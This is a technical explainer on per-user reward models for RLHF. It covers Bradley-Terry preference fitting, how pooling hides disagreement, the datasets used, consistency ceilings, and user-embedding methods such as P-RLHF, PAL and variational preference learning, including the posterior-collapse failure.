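# Per-user reward models: user embeddings, shared reward components and low-rank adaptation

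## What a per-user reward model is

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher the better people like the response. Developers train reward models on human judgments, then use the scores to tune a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most reward models are population models, which are trained on everyone's pooled judgments and give a response the same score whoever is reading it. A per-user reward model gives each person their own scores, but all users share most of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

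The reason to model users individually is that some people want a detailed answer and others a short one, so no single ranking of the two answers suits both. It is less clear whether the individual part of the model helps much in practice. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on simulated users. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 real people to judge models tuned on preferences those people had given two years earlier. Adapting to each person gave only a marginal gain over training on the pooled preferences.

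### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is the comparison. A person reads a prompt x and two responses, a and b, and picks one. Training has to work back from such choices to scores, and the usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model each response has a score r, and the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

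P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. To fit the scores, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, minimize the standard logistic loss over all the comparisons:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the chosen response scores 2.2 higher than the other, the loss is about 0.1. If it scores 2.2 lower, the loss is 2.3, and training adjusts the parameters to raise its score.

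The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0 (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*). *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds the user by changing r(x, y) to r(x, y, u), where y is the response and u identifies the user. The probability of choosing response a over response b becomes σ(r(x, a, u) − r(x, b, u)). Adding a constant to all of one person's scores, as a generous marker might, would not change this probability because the constant cancels in the subtraction, so the user term has to alter how responses compare with each other. Two people's scores also don't share a unit, since a wide gap can mean that someone cares a great deal or only that they choose consistently.

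The only thing Poddar and colleagues need beyond ordinary RLHF data is several comparisons that they know came from the same person.

### What pooling does

Suppose 70% of users choose response A over response B with probability 0.9, and the other 30% choose A with probability 0.1. Pooling their data leaves only the overall probability of choosing A, which is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The reward gap that fits this probability is log(0.66 / 0.34), which by coincidence is also 0.66. The majority's own gap is 2.2 and the minority's is −2.2, so the fitted gap describes neither group. It is also smaller than the average of the two gaps weighted by group size, which is 0.88.

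A population model with this gap predicts A every time. It correctly predicts 90% of the majority's choices and 10% of the minority's, or 66% overall. A model with the correct gap for each group would correctly predict 90% of the choices in both.

The same 0.66 could also come from a population in which everyone wavers and leans slightly towards A. Telling the two cases apart requires comparisons labelled by user, because pooled comparisons look the same in both. If each person is asked the question twice, and their two answers are independent apart from their own leaning, the answers agree 82% of the time in the divided population and 55% of the time in the wavering one. A per-user reward model relies on this kind of consistency within each person's answers.

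When users are evenly split, their preferences cancel out in a pooled reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response to a casual one and another who prefers the reverse. The model scores the two responses roughly equally and satisfies neither user. When most users agree, the pooled model follows the majority. Poddar and colleagues simulated a household robot that puts away a bowl for five users who didn't all prefer the same place. Most ranked the desk first, and the pooled reward converged on the desk for all five.

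Pooling can lose less than these examples suggest. Where people agree, there are no differences to lose. With a single simulated user in the data, the per-user method of Poddar and colleagues scored 77.2% and the pooled baseline 77.0%. Even where people differ, Kirk and colleagues observe in the PRISM-X experiment that their preferences are partly correlated with the prompts they write, so a pooled model can pick up some of these differences from the prompt alone.

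### Between one model for everyone and one model for each person

A population model uses the same parameters for every user. Dong and colleagues instead train a separate reward model for each person on that person's comparisons alone, so the models share only the pretrained language model they start from. In theory, this is optimal for anyone with enough data, but few people have enough. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, consider it impractical to gather that much data, or even to store a small separate set of parameters, for every user. Training one model per demographic group is a compromise, but Bose and colleagues object that it can miss differences within a group.

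The methods in this report mostly lie between the two ends:

- A text description puts information about the person into the prompt in ordinary words, and the model that reads it is the same for everyone.
- A user embedding is a learned vector that stands for one person and goes into a shared model as an extra input.
- User weights say how much each of a small set of shared reward functions, the basis rewards, counts for one person.
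- An adapter is a small set of trained parameters added to a frozen model, and each person can have their own.
- A per-user policy does without separate scores and makes the policy, the language model that writes the responses, depend on the user directly.

The boundaries between these designs are loose. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues train a per-user policy that takes a user embedding as input, and they build each embedding as a weighted mix of vectors from a bank that all users share. In practice, the designs differ in how many parameters must be estimated from each person's own comparisons. A few choices might be enough to estimate a handful of user weights, but not the parameters of a whole language model.

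### Three matrices that may have low rank

Researchers describe much of their work in this area as "low-rank", a term that can refer to three different matrices. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows needed to build all of its rows by scaling and adding.

The table of users by items has one row per user, one column per item (a prompt and a response), and the user's reward in each cell. Bose and colleagues assume that this table factorizes as P = WR, where R holds B rows of basis rewards, W holds B weights for each user, and B is far smaller than the number of users or items. This low-rank assumption means that people's tastes vary in only a few ways. In the 70/30 example, which has a single pair of responses, one row would be enough if the minority could have a negative weight. The full table is too large to write out because it has a column for every text that a language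 model could produce, so Bose and colleagues replace R with a function that computes B rewards for any prompt and response.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a large weight matrix inside a language model and trains only an update to it, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. This saves memory and involves no assumption about people. Poddar and colleagues use LoRA to fine-tune their reward model, and all their users share the same fine-tuned weights.

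If each user has their own adapter, flattening each user's weight update into a row and stacking the rows gives a matrix with one row per user. If this matrix has low rank, every user's update is a weighted sum of a few common updates. Low-rank adapters don't guarantee this, because a thousand users could each have a rank-one update in unrelated directions. Conversely, full-rank updates give a matrix of rank one if they are all multiples of the same update. The rank of this matrix is more closely related to the rank of the user-by-item reward table than to the rank of each LoRA adapter. For small updates, the reward changes roughly in proportion to the update, so k common updates produce a reward table of rank at most about k + 1, where the extra one comes from the frozen model's own scores.

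### Seen and unseen users

Seen users are the people whose comparisons helped train the shared parameters, and unseen users are those whose comparisons did not. For a seen user, the model has to predict the person's choices on new pairs of responses. For an unseen user, the model first estimates only the individual part from a few of the person's comparisons, called the support set, and then has to predict their other choices. The usual measure in both cases is held-out pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training in which the model gives the chosen response the higher score.

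A per-user reward model can do better than a population model on seen users but worse on unseen ones. In a test that Bose and colleagues ran on real people's ratings, an earlier per-user method called PAL reached 70.8% on seen users and 59.0% on unseen ones, compared with 64.0% and 61.0% for the population model.

### The datasets that recur

Three of the datasets record the judgments of real people.

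*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between 21 language models and people born in 75 countries, on subjects the participants chose. They rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and researchers convert the ratings into comparisons.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset for which annotators in five countries each chose among four responses. The researchers prompted a model to write contrasting responses together, because independently sampled responses tend to express the same values and so give people little to disagree about.

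The Reddit TL;DR dataset comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired labelers to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and kept labelers partly for agreeing with the researchers' judgments. This is sensible quality control, but it removes some of the disagreement that a per-user model needs.

In the other four datasets the users are simulated.

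PersonalLLM has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, all scored by ten existing reward models. Zollo and colleagues create each user by drawing random weights for those ten models. The table of users by items therefore has rank at most ten, which suits any method that assumes basis rewards. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users faithfully represent human behavior. Experimenters also choose how much data each user has. *PAFO* (2026), a study of fairness in personalized reward models, simulates 100 users with 20 samples each, while Bose and colleagues give 45 examples to each seen user and 9 to each unseen one.

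Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) created P-SOUPS in *Personalized Soups* by having GPT-4 judge responses to 10,000 prompts according to one of six preferences. The preferences form three opposed pairs (elementary or expert, concise or full, friendly or unfriendly), so choosing one from each pair gives eight possible combinations. The version that Dong and colleagues use has six users and 53,000 comparisons.

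UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 reuse UltraFeedback, a collection of responses scored separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Poddar and colleagues had each simulated user judge by only one of these attributes. UF-P-2 has a helpfulness user and an honesty user, and leaves out every pair of responses on which the two agree. UF-P-4 has a user for each attribute and leaves out only the pairs on which all four agree, so partial agreement among users remains, as *CoPL* (2025) notes. The two users in UF-P-2 disagree on every remaining pair, so a population model, which ignores the user, is right half the time. The pooled GPT-2 model of Poddar and colleagues scored 49.8%. Beating a population model on UF-P-2 shows that a method can tell two opposed users apart, but not how much real people differ.

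| Dataset | Who judges | Number of users | Comparisons per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real people | 1,500 | 19 (median) |
| Community Alignment | Real people | 3,603 | 67 (median) |
| Reddit TL;DR | Real people, hired as labelers | 40 with at least 50 comparisons | About 4,000 (mean) |
| PersonalLLM | Weighted mixes of reward models | Set by the experimenter | Set by the experimenter |
| P-SOUPS | GPT-4 | 6 preferences, or 8 combinations | About 9,000, if the six share them equally |
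| UF-P-2 | Attribute scores | 2 | About 4,000 |
| UF-P-4 | Attribute scores | 4 | About 7,500 |

Real data thus come either from many people with tens of comparisons each or from a few dozen labelers with thousands each. Models usually train on less than these counts suggest. Zhang and colleagues report the PRISM median, but Bose and colleagues had fewer than four PRISM training examples per person after dropping participants with fewer than six conversations and setting aside half of each remaining person's data for testing. From TL;DR, Bose and colleagues drew only 100 or 150 comparisons for each seen user, and Dong and colleagues kept only the five most prolific labelers.

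## Checking whether people's preferences differ enough to model

Before training per-user parameters, developers can check whether people's preferences differ enough, and are steady enough, for a per-user reward model to help. They need to measure how often people disagree about the same pair of responses, how many people regularly disagree with the majority, how often a person makes the same choice when shown the same pair again, and how accurate a single reward model for all users already is.

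### Disagreement and minorities

Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in three datasets. They call a pair of responses controversial if any user chose differently from the others, and highly controversial if at least 30% of users went against the majority. They call someone a minority user if that person's choices match the majority vote on less than half of the pairs.

| Dataset | Users | Controversial pairs | Highly controversial pairs | Users' agreement with the majority vote |
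|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The six simulated users in P-SOUPS hold opposed preferences by design. None of them counts as a minority user under the 50% threshold, yet the majority vote matches each user's preferences only slightly better than chance. The threshold can therefore miss disagreement in an evenly split population, even though it detects a lone dissenter.

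The eight PersonalLLM users here are eight of its reward models, and one of them agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs. One or two dissenters out of eight make a pair controversial but not highly controversial, which is why the percentage of controversial pairs is so much higher than the percentage of highly controversial ones.

The TL;DR users are the only real people in the table, and none of them is a minority user. Their scores are slightly inflated because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. If five people chose at random, each would match the group's majority 69% of the time, so 69% is a fairer baseline for TL;DR than 50%. The share of controversial pairs also depends on group size, since adding users can only raise it.

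### The consistency ceiling

People can disagree because their preferences differ or because they answer inconsistently. Two people with identical tastes who are equally careless will disagree with each other as often as each would change their own answers if asked again. A disagreement rate therefore means little unless it is compared with how often the same person gives a different answer to a repeated question.

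The repeat rate also limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose a person has a settled preference on every pair but picks the other response with probability p, independently each time. Their choice repeats if they follow their preference on both occasions or flip it on both:

repeat rate c = (1 − p)² + p²

If c is 0.8, then p is 0.11. A model that knew this person's preferences perfectly would still miss the 11% of recorded choices that were flipped, so it would score about 89%. In general:

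ceiling = (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2

The formula assumes that a flip is equally likely on every pair. In practice some choices are easy and others are nearly random, which lowers the ceiling for a given repeat rate. A person who always repeats their choice on 60% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 40% also has a repeat rate of 80%, but no model can predict the random choices, so the ceiling is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. A repeat rate of 80% therefore means a ceiling between 80% and 89%. If people remember their first answer and give it again, the true ceiling is even lower.

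This makes the TL;DR figures look less like evidence of different tastes. Five people with identical tastes and a repeat rate of 80% would still disagree when judging the same pairs. If every judgment were equally likely to flip, 45% of the pairs would be controversial and 10% highly controversial. If they instead answered some pairs at random and the rest consistently, the shares would be 38% and 25%. In TL;DR, the shares are 49% and 27%. Carelessness alone could come close to producing the disagreement among TL;DR's labelers, but their repeat rate is unknown because Dong and colleagues had no repeated judgments to measure it with.

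Few preference datasets contain repeated judgments, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes some. Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

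The formula gives a ceiling of 80% for a repeat rate of 68%, though uneven difficulty could lower the ceiling towards 68%. The repeat rate comes from only 75 comparisons, so its sampling error is about 11 points either way. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counts as a failure to repeat although it isn't a reversal. On the other hand, the researchers had picked pairs of responses that differed a lot, and people may well be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

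PRISM-X provides a second estimate. Participants rated and ranked four models after talking to them, and Kirk and colleagues compared the two sets of answers. The favourite was the same in 68.8% of trials. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, was 0.57. If there were no ties, about 78% of pairs kept their order, which gives a ceiling of at most 88%. People gave both answers in one sitting, so these figures probably overstate how consistent they would be from week to week.

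Simulated users don't change their answers as people do, which makes personalization look easier than it is. A PersonalLLM user is a fixed formula, so a model can in principle predict its choices with 100% accuracy. Its choices also carry more information for training. A choice that a person flips 11% of the time carries about half as much information as a reliable one, and a choice flipped 20% of the time carries a little over a quarter as much. A model would therefore need roughly two to four times as many comparisons from such people to learn the same amount.

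Simulated users played by a language model are less consistent. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a study of personalizing models by merging them, gave each of its language-model judges a persona. The judges' preferences were consistent when they saw the same pairs of responses again about thirteen hours later, but changed for 16.5% to 36.3% of inputs when the two responses swapped places. The study leaves those judgments out of its win rates, so the remaining ones look more consistent than the judges were. Dong and colleagues list P-SOUPS as perfectly consistent, but that is an assumption, because GPT-4 produced its labels.

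### The room for personalization

Dong and colleagues call the gap between the ceiling and the population model's accuracy the room for personalization. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted a population model on part of Community Alignment. It scored 67%, and adding per-user terms did not reliably improve it. If the annotators repeat their choices 80% of the time, the room for personalization is between 13 and 22 points. For simulated users with the same population accuracy, it would be 33 points.

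Those points are not a forecast of what a per-user model will gain, because a population model also makes many errors that have nothing to do with individual taste, such as giving a wrong response a high score. A better population model would remove some of these errors. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tried both approaches on PRISM. Adding personal information of any kind raised accuracy on held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while switching to a stronger population model raised it by 1.11.

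If several people have judged each pair, the majority vote can separate the two kinds of error. No population model can do better on average than the majority vote of the people it is trying to predict, so any gap between the model and the vote calls for a better population model. Only the gap between the vote and the ceiling requires a per-user model. In TL;DR, the vote matches 81% to 87% of each person's choices. Dong and colleagues think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9, which would put the ceiling at 95% at most and leave a gap of 8 to 14 points, or less if the labelers were more careless. When they compared methods, personalization did indeed help little on TL;DR, and it helped most on P-SOUPS.

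### Responses too similar to reveal a difference

All of these measurements depend on which responses people were offered. If the responses all express the same values, choices between them can't show that the people's own values differ.

Zhang and colleagues tested how serious this is by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and showed each person 20 of them. Each prompt came with four responses: two prepared to represent opposite values, one prepared to fall between them, and a Llama model's default answer. Most prompts contrasted either traditional with secular values, or an emphasis on security with an emphasis on self-expression, which are the two main dimensions on which people differ in the World Values Survey.

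The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant dimension and averaged the scores for each person. Most people in every country scored near the middle, but a substantial share fell in each of the four corners. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the answers were secular and favoured self-expression. The region covered by those answers included only 41% of people's scores.

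Some of the spread among people must be chance. If the two dimensions had equal shares of the prompts, each person saw about seven per dimension. With that few, someone picking at random among the three prepared responses would get an average that varies by about 0.15 (one standard deviation) on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores are averages over many more answers, so they would be closer together in any case. Samples from the models give more direct evidence. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers sampled from a model included no traditional one, or none that favoured security. Offering people four such answers can't show who would have preferred the missing kind.

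To test how this affects training, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between responses to PRISM prompts according to one fixed value, such as traditional over secular. They varied only the source of the responses. When the responses were independent samples, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the value hardly more than before. The researchers then had a single model write contrasting responses together, a method they call negatively correlated sampling. Models trained on choices among these responses expressed the value better than the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

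Community Alignment uses this method for the first turn of each conversation, with three contrasting responses and one default answer. Averaged over models, the method raised the chance that a set of four responses included the neglected values, from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for security. The dataset also has 2,582 prompts for which at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can directly measure disagreement on the same pair.

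Contrasting responses help show whether people differ, but they overstate how much the differences matter in ordinary use. There, the choice is among one chatbot's likely answers, which are often similar. Choices between such answers reveal little about people's preferences. In PRISM, participants chose between two samples from the same model after the first turn of a conversation. Chen and colleagues correctly predicted only 54.8% of these later choices from the group's first-turn preferences, compared with 50% for guessing.

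### Telling taste from topic

PRISM is also limited for this purpose because participants wrote their own prompts. Suppose one person asks only for recipes and picks the longer answers, and another asks only for quick facts and picks the shorter ones. The first person may like long answers, or everyone may want recipes to be long. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and we could distinguish them only by seeing which answers the first person picks when asking for a fact.

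If each prompt x belongs to a single person, the prompt already identifies the user. A flexible enough population model r(x, y) can then fit every training choice as well as a per-user model r(x, y, u) can, even if users' preferences differ. The opposite error is also possible, because a user embedding can learn what a person tends to ask about. This will raise accuracy on held-out prompts about the same subjects without capturing any taste that carries over to new subjects.

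People choose different topics, and this can be mistaken for a difference in preferences. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and that Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. They give the hypothetical example of men asking more about aliens. If GPT-4 answers questions about aliens poorly, men will seem to dislike GPT-4.

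Topic also changes what people reward. Chen and colleagues compared only responses to the same prompt, which kept the person and the question fixed. An increase of one standard deviation in length raised a response's rating by 5.56 points on a 100-point scale, and by a further 1.68 points in conversations about controversial subjects. Someone who writes mostly controversial prompts will therefore seem to like long responses more than most people do, even if their taste is average.

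Some of the differences between people are still real. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences differed even among participants who had asked essentially the same question, including seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists. Chen and colleagues separated the part of each person's preferences that was stable across conversations from the part that changed with the conversation. They found stable differences in how much people rewarded several features, most of all length. But with a median of six conversations per person, the estimates for individuals were poor.

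The most direct remedy is to give many people the same prompts, as Community Alignment does for part of its data. Its annotators wrote the other opening prompts and all later prompts themselves, so only some of the opening turns are free of the confound. Shared prompts may make people's choices less consistent. Dong and colleagues cite survey research in which people gave less stable answers on subjects they had no strong views about, and a prompt chosen by a researcher is more likely to be about such a subject than one the annotator wrote.

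## Learning a vector for each user

If people's preferences differ enough to model, the reward model needs an input that identifies who is judging. Most methods use a user embedding, but they differ in how they obtain this vector and where it enters the model.

### Identifiers, lookup tables and shared banks

The simplest method is to write a user identifier, such as "user 17", before the prompt, which adds no parameters. The language model converts the identifier into vectors as it does any other text, but those vectors come from pretraining and carry no information about the person. Fine-tuning has to change the shared weights so that the model scores responses differently for "user 17" and "user 18", although the two inputs are almost the same.

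Dong and colleagues tested a user identifier and a learned vector for each user with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. On P-SOUPS, which has six opposed users, the identifier gave 50% accuracy after 50,000 comparisons, no better than guessing, while the learned vectors gave 86%. On PersonalLLM, the identifier raised accuracy by 11 points for two of the eight users but lowered it for four others. Learned vectors need enough data. With only 1,000 comparisons from P-SOUPS, they scored 55%, while separate models for each user scored 74%.

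A lookup table gives each person a row of numbers that are free parameters. Training adjusts each row to fit that person's comparisons, while everyone's comparisons train the rest of the model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call their framework P-RLHF and write each row as a sum:

e_u = e_0 + o_u

e_0 is a generic vector that all users share, and o_u is user u's offset from it. Someone with typical tastes needs only a small offset.

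A free vector can represent any taste that the shared model is able to express. But one person's comparisons do nothing to improve another person's offset, even if the two have identical tastes. Li and colleagues also propose mixing each vector from a shared bank:

e_u = V w_u

V holds K vectors, and w_u holds K weights that set how much of each one goes into the person's vector. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the person belongs to a cluster and has the same vector as everyone else in it. Otherwise, the vector is a blend. When two people have weight on the same vector in V, data from both helps to fit it, but each person's vector is limited to weighted combinations of the vectors in V.

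The two designs need very different numbers of parameters. Suppose the user's vector takes the form of ten tokens, each 4,096 numbers wide, which is a common width for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A free vector then has 40,960 numbers. With as many users as PRISM, the totals are:

| Design | Numbers per user | Total for 1,500 users, including any bank |
|---|---|---|
| Free vectors | 40,960 | 61.4 million |
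| Bank of 100 vectors | 100 | 4.2 million |
| Bank of 10 vectors | 10 | 0.42 million |

A choice between two responses gives at most one bit of information. The median PRISM participant's 19 comparisons therefore cannot determine 40,960 numbers, though they might give a rough estimate of ten weights.

### Where the vector enters the model

A language model processes text as a sequence of token vectors. Li and colleagues represent the user with soft tokens, which are extra vectors that don't correspond to any word, and put them before the prompt. Every layer of the model can then combine them with the text, so the same vector could favour short answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones. The drawback is that scoring the same response for another user requires running the whole model again.

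A small network can instead take the user's vector e_u and the final hidden state h(x, y), which the language model produces after reading the prompt and response, and output the score. The language model, which accounts for most of the computation, then runs only once per response, however many users there are. The small network has to be nonlinear. A linear one would compute a·h(x, y) + b·e_u, and the second term is the same for both responses being compared, so the user would have no effect on which one scores higher. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses the user's vector to modulate the features of the response, with a stronger effect when the evidence about the user's taste is clearer.

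A third option is to multiply the vector with the response features:

r(x, y, u) = e_u · h(x, y)

An ordinary reward model ends with the same kind of weighted sum but uses the same weights for everyone, whereas here each person has their own. Reversing the sign of a person's vector reverses all their preferences. This approach is limited because each feature has a fixed weight for a given person. To represent someone who likes long answers only to technical questions, the shared model has to supply a feature for that combination.

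If the user's vector is also a weighted sum of K vectors from a shared bank, the product becomes a weighted sum of K basis rewards, one per vector. Soft tokens built from the same bank do not give basis rewards because the layers above them are nonlinear, so an equal mix of two vectors may not produce the average of their scores.

### A generic user for strangers

A lookup table has no row for someone who was not in the training data. Li and colleagues handle this by training on an extra, generic user u0, whose vector is e_0 in the free-vector design. Each comparison enters the loss twice, once with the person's own vector and once with the generic one:

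loss = α · L(u) + (1 − α) · L(u0)

L is the usual logistic loss, computed with the scores for the user in brackets.

The model learns only the generic user when α = 0, which makes it a population model, and it gets no training in scoring for new users when α = 1. With α between 0 and 1, it learns a per-user model and a population model in the same network, and new users get the population model's scores.

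In the earlier example, 70% of users lean towards response A and 30% towards B. When a minority user chooses B, it scores 2.2 higher than A with that user's own vector, for a loss of 0.11, but 0.66 lower with the generic vector, for a loss of 1.08. At α = 0.5 the total loss is 0.59. Training can't reduce the generic loss for this user without increasing it for the majority, so u0 ends up where it would in a pooled model, and a new user who belongs to the minority gets the majority's ranking.

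Li and colleagues tested these choices on P-DPO, a version of P-RLHF that trains the policy directly. They scored each response by how much more likely it was under the trained policy than under the original model. The users were the ten most prolific TL;DR labelers, but their preferences were simulated so that seven always chose the longer summary and three always chose the shorter one. Each user had ten soft tokens and α was 0.5, except where the table lists other values.

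| Version | Accuracy on seen users | Accuracy on unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| No user vector | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Free vectors | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| Free vectors, one token | 88.8% | 54.9% |
| Free vectors, α = 1 | 93.5% | 54.9% |
| Free vectors without the shared e_0 | 88.9% | 54.8% |
| Bank of five vectors | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| Bank of two vectors | 72.8% | 55.0% |

The generic loss lowered accuracy on seen users by about 2.5 points. It stabilized accuracy on unseen users, which fluctuated wildly during training when α was 1, but the model still did no better on them than one with no user vector. It could not have done much better, because 64% of the unseen users' comparisons came from people assigned to prefer longer summaries, and a model that always picked the longer one would have scored 64%.

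A bank of two vectors should have been enough, since the data contained only two tastes, yet its accuracy on the minority was 51%. Two vectors could represent the two groups, but training did not reliably find the right ones. The good results also come from an easy problem. Each user had about 2,300 training comparisons on average, all perfectly consistent and all depending on length. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work for a person with 19 comparisons and mixed motives.

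### Ideal points and prototypes

A product with response features means that more of a liked feature is always better. In practice someone may want an answer of about 200 words and dislike both shorter and longer ones. The ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, handles this by giving each person a preferred point and making responses better the closer they are to it. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, apply it to reward models:

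r(x, y, u) = −‖f(x, y) − c_u‖²

The function f, which all users share, maps a prompt and response to a point, and c_u is user u's ideal point in the same space. This function has to be learned because distances between a language model's own representations of two texts may not match how similar people find the texts.

Suppose that f measures only length, in hundreds of words, and that one person's ideal is 2. Responses of 100, 200 and 400 words get rewards of −1, 0 and −4, so this person likes the 200-word response best. For someone whose ideal is 5, the rewards are −16, −9 and −1, and the 400-word response is the favorite.

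Multiplying out the square shows how close this is to the earlier product:

r(x, y, u) = 2 f(x, y) · c_u − ‖f(x, y)‖² − ‖c_u‖²

The last term cancels in any comparison, leaving a product of response features and a user vector, minus a penalty on extreme responses that is the same for every user.

PAL learns K prototype points that all users share, and each user's ideal point is a weighted average of them. The weights are at least zero and add up to one. For example, with prototypes at 1 and 5, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give an ideal point of 2. For a new user, PAL keeps f and the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights. If there are two prototypes, it has to learn only one number, because the first weight determines the second.

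The model also shares information between people through the prototypes. When a comparison shows that a person's ideal point is off, training moves each prototype in proportion to the person's weight on it. In this example, the first prototype moves three times as far as the second. Moving a prototype also moves the ideal point of everyone else who has weight on it. However, the model can't represent an ideal point more extreme than the prototypes, such as 7 when the prototypes are at 1 and 5.

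A second version, PAL-B, replaces each prototype with a function of the prompt, so a person's ideal can be long for one question and short for another. It scores a response by taking the product of the response and that ideal. The later paper *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) also uses a product in its PAL baseline.

Adding prototypes made almost no difference on the real choices of TL;DR labelers. Chen, Rege and colleagues got 59.3% on seen users with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. They attribute this to the strict rubric the labelers followed, which fits with how often the labelers agreed with one another. PAL did much better on data with disagreement built in. In one test, the researchers added colour filters to images and simulated two groups who liked different filters. PAL scored 95.2% at the highest proportion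 of filtered images, against 75.4% for a single shared reward.

In a revised version of the paper, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared PAL with P-DPO on the simulated length preferences. With two prototypes, PAL reached 92.8% on seen users and 91.6% on unseen ones. They report the second figure as a 36-point lead over P-DPO, but PAL had ten comparisons from each new user and P-DPO had none. Most of that lead probably comes from having those ten comparisons when there are only two tastes to choose between. The comparison on seen users is fairer, and it shows that two shared components can be enough for two tastes, even though P-RLHF's bank of two was not enough.

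### Computing the vector with an encoder

An encoder is a network that takes a person's past comparisons as input and outputs their vector, so the model doesn't need to store or train a row for each user. The encoder can compute a new person's vector from their support set and run again after they make more choices. Some encoders work on a graph of users and responses, an idea from recommender systems.

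Poddar and colleagues use an encoder in variational preference learning (VPL). Its output is a probability distribution over the vector z, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each dimension, because a few comparisons are compatible with many tastes. The model draws z from this distribution and uses it to score responses. Training maximizes:

average log-probability of the person's choices − β · KL

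The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For each dimension it equals:

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

If the encoder outputs the prior, the penalty is zero. A mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 in one dimension give a penalty of 0.60. Raising the probability of a choice from 50% to 90% adds 0.59 to the log-likelihood, so with β = 1 the dimension roughly offsets its penalty if it improves the typical choice by that much. If z improves the log-likelihood by less than the penalty, the best solution is to output the prior for everyone. The penalty therefore reduces overfitting to a few comparisons, but it can also remove the personalization altogether.

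### When the vector does not work

Kim and Kim found that VPL can ignore z, a failure called posterior collapse. They plotted the vectors of simulated users. On a toy dataset about favourite pets, with one prompt for everyone, the vectors formed separate groups for different types of users. On UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, the vectors merged into a single cluster. The collapse is harmful on UF-P-2 because a model that ignores the user can do no better than chance on that dataset.

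Kim and Kim suggest two reasons why the reward model ignores z. First, long texts and noisy choices are hard to compress, so z is unreliable early in training and the model learns to ignore it. Second, the model also receives the full prompt and response, which may be enough to fit the training choices without z. This should be easiest in data like PRISM, where the prompt can already identify the person.

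To detect the failure, one can swap the chosen and rejected responses in all of a person's comparisons and run the encoder again. Someone with exactly opposite preferences should get a different vector. On the pets data, an encoder built on Llama-3.2-3B gave means that were roughly the negative of the originals, with the variances unchanged. With Llama-3.1-8B, the output was the same before and after the swap. Fitting the choices without z may have been easier with the larger model, but testing one model of each size is weak evidence for that.

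Their remedy adds a loss term that rewards opposite means and equal variances for the original and swapped comparisons. This forces the encoder to respond to the person's choices, but it doesn't by itself make the reward model use the encoder's output. The swapped comparisons also describe an unrealistic person, who would prefer false answers to true ones as well as short answers to long ones.

If a per-user model doesn't use the user vector, its accuracy also matches the population model's for every user. Dong and colleagues report identical accuracies, to two decimal places, for VPL and the population model on the eight PersonalLLM users, including 35% for the user who most often disagrees with the majority. Either VPL didn't use the vector or the row is a copying error. Swapping users' vectors and seeing whether the scores change is a direct check that also works for lookup tables.

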